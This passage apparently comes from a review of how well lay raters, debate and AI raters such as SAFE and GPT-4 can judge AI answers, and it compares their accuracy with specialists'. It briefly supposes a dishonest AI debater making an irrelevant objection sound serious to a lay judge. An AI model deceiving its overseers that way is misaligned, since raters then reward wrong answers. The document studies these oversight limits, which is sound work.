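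For individuals, this is 63% on the reading questions and 55% on the exam questions, which is not a large difference. The difference is larger for the weighted votes, at 83% and 50%. Votes at maximum confidence were also right more often on the reading questions (88%) than on the exam questions (81%). Help therefore seems to have helped more when people lacked a text than when they lacked knowledge. But only four people did each task, and the reading group could check the chatbot's quotations against the story, while the exam group could not look anything up.

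Research on debate supports the same conclusion. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which judges did not consistently do better with debate than alone unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked. They also cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, which found that when the debaters have no such information, debate helps only if they are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A strong chatbot may be better at this than a lay rater, but it would not be on any claim that it gets wrong itself.

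The difference is probably in how hard the evidence is to interpret once someone has found it. Michael and colleagues chose questions that a single quotation would not easily settle, but any fluent reader could understand the passages the debaters revealed. A debate about the enzyme in the drug answer would be just as easy to follow. One side would quote the label naming CYP3A4, and the judge would see that it does not match CYP2D6.

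A debate over the 3.7% figure would be very different. One side could cite the study of older statin users, and the other could reply that the study pooled several drugs and counted only hospital admissions for severe muscle breakdown. Both would be quoting a real source accurately. The judge would have to decide how much the objection matters, which a lay rater cannot do. A better debater might explain the objection well enough for the rater to judge it, but a dishonest one could make an irrelevant objection sound just as serious.

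Michael and colleagues recognize this limit, describing their setup as a narrow version of the gap between experts and non-experts. They say it is unclear whether the results extend to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in reasoning skill. Their judges also started with no opinion, because the stories were fiction, whereas lay raters often start with a mistaken belief, such as the idea that a tire with a punctured sidewall can be patched.

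A strong result with a hidden text is therefore best treated as an upper estimate for technical subjects. The difference between that estimate and the real figure probably depends on how many claims raters can settle from a few readable passages, and it may change as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study of four oversight games, debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

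### AI raters as replacements

If people add little to an AI rater's accuracy, a project may prefer to use the AI alone. One widely copied design is the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024. It splits a long answer into single facts, rewrites each so it makes sense by itself, drops those irrelevant to the question, and checks the rest with web searches. Findeis and colleagues report that SAFE sometimes did better than non-expert human annotators.

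In their own test with planted errors, where non-expert people were right 77% of the time when they did not call a tie, they also gave AI models a fact-checking tool based on SAFE. The results for GPT-4o depended on its instructions as well as its tools:

| Instructions to GPT-4o | Without fact-checking tool | With fact-checking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better answer | 63% | 81% |
| Longer instructions, including to write its own answer first | 78% | 80% |

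With simple instructions, web search made GPT-4o much more accurate. But longer instructions without search did nearly as well, so a better prompt can produce some of the apparent benefit of checking facts. The 77% accuracy for people excludes the pairs they called ties, which were 18% of the total. Counting each tie as half right lowers their accuracy to about 72% and widens the AI's lead.

These results show that an AI rater can outperform lay people at spotting planted errors in long answers, but not that it can replace a specialist. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared an AI judge with specialists and lay people. They wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answer each one. Ten registered dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and ten lay people per field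 chose the better answer, as did GPT-4.

| Agreement on the better answer | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 and specialists | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, and specialists | 68% | 64% |
| Specialists with one another | 75% | 72% |

GPT-4 agreed with lay people more often than with specialists. Szymanski and colleagues suspect this is because developers train models mostly on lay people's preferences. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert brought it slightly closer to the specialists and further from the lay people. Hwang and colleagues later found that an AI judge's scores similarly correlated better with near-experts' scores than with deep experts'.

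The specialists' explanations suggest what GPT-4 missed. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the user what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often failed to mention such dangers and tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one. The specialists preferred short answers when extra detail might confuse or worry a patient.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The study reports a p-value below 0.0001 for the difference between lay people and specialists, but it used only 25 questions in each field. The agreement rates are all consistent with one verdict per question. If that is how they were calculated, the gap is four questions on diet and five on mental health, and the combined p-value is about 0.05. The raters chose the answer that was better overall, which depends on tone and usefulness as well as accuracy. When GPT-4 was asked specifically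 which answer was more accurate, it agreed with the dietitians 56% of the time and with the psychologists 80% of the time, but these figures are based on even fewer questions.

### Validating an AI rater on labels from people who could not check

Before using an AI rater, developers usually compare its verdicts with human ones. If the humans could not check the claims, the AI scores higher for making the same mistakes they did. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with lay people 80% of the time but agreed less often with specialists. A developer who validated it only against lay people might have been satisfied and missed the problem.

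Comparing AI raters with lay people's labels can even favor the worse rater. Suppose lay people label 200 claims about drugs. They judge 176 correctly but accept 24 false claims that sound plausible. One AI rater makes the same 24 mistakes and no others, while another judges all 200 claims correctly. The first agrees with all 200 labels, and the second agrees with only 176.

| | Agreement with lay labels | True accuracy |
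|---|---|---|
| AI rater that shares the lay mistakes | 100% | 88% |
| AI rater that makes no mistakes | 88% | 100% |

Suppose a developer chooses an AI that makes the same mistakes as lay raters. If that AI then advises the lay people who label the next set of claims, they will become more confident in those mistakes, and their new labels will seem to confirm that the AI is reliable. At every step, the raters may agree more with each other and with the AI without any improvement in accuracy.

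Collecting more lay labels doesn't solve this, and neither does asking a specialist to settle only the disputed claims. Such a review misses shared mistakes, as in *DeepFact*. In the example, it could show that the second AI rater was right, but it would never reveal the first one's mistake.

Planting errors avoids the problem because the researchers know which claims they changed. Findeis and colleagues could say that their AI raters beat lay people without having anyone else judge the answers. But an AI rater may be good at catching planted errors and bad at catching the ones AI systems make naturally, especially if it was trained on text similar to theirs. For example, it may have learned the same false claim about an enzyme as the chatbot that wrote the answer.

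Expert labels on a random sample of claims cover natural errors as well. The sample has to include claims on which everyone agrees, and the experts should judge each claim before seeing the AI's verdict. This is expensive, and *DeepFact* showed that experts can miss errors too. Jain and colleagues expect good labels to become harder to collect as AI systems improve, because fewer people will be able to tell whether an AI rater's verdict is better or worse than an expert's.
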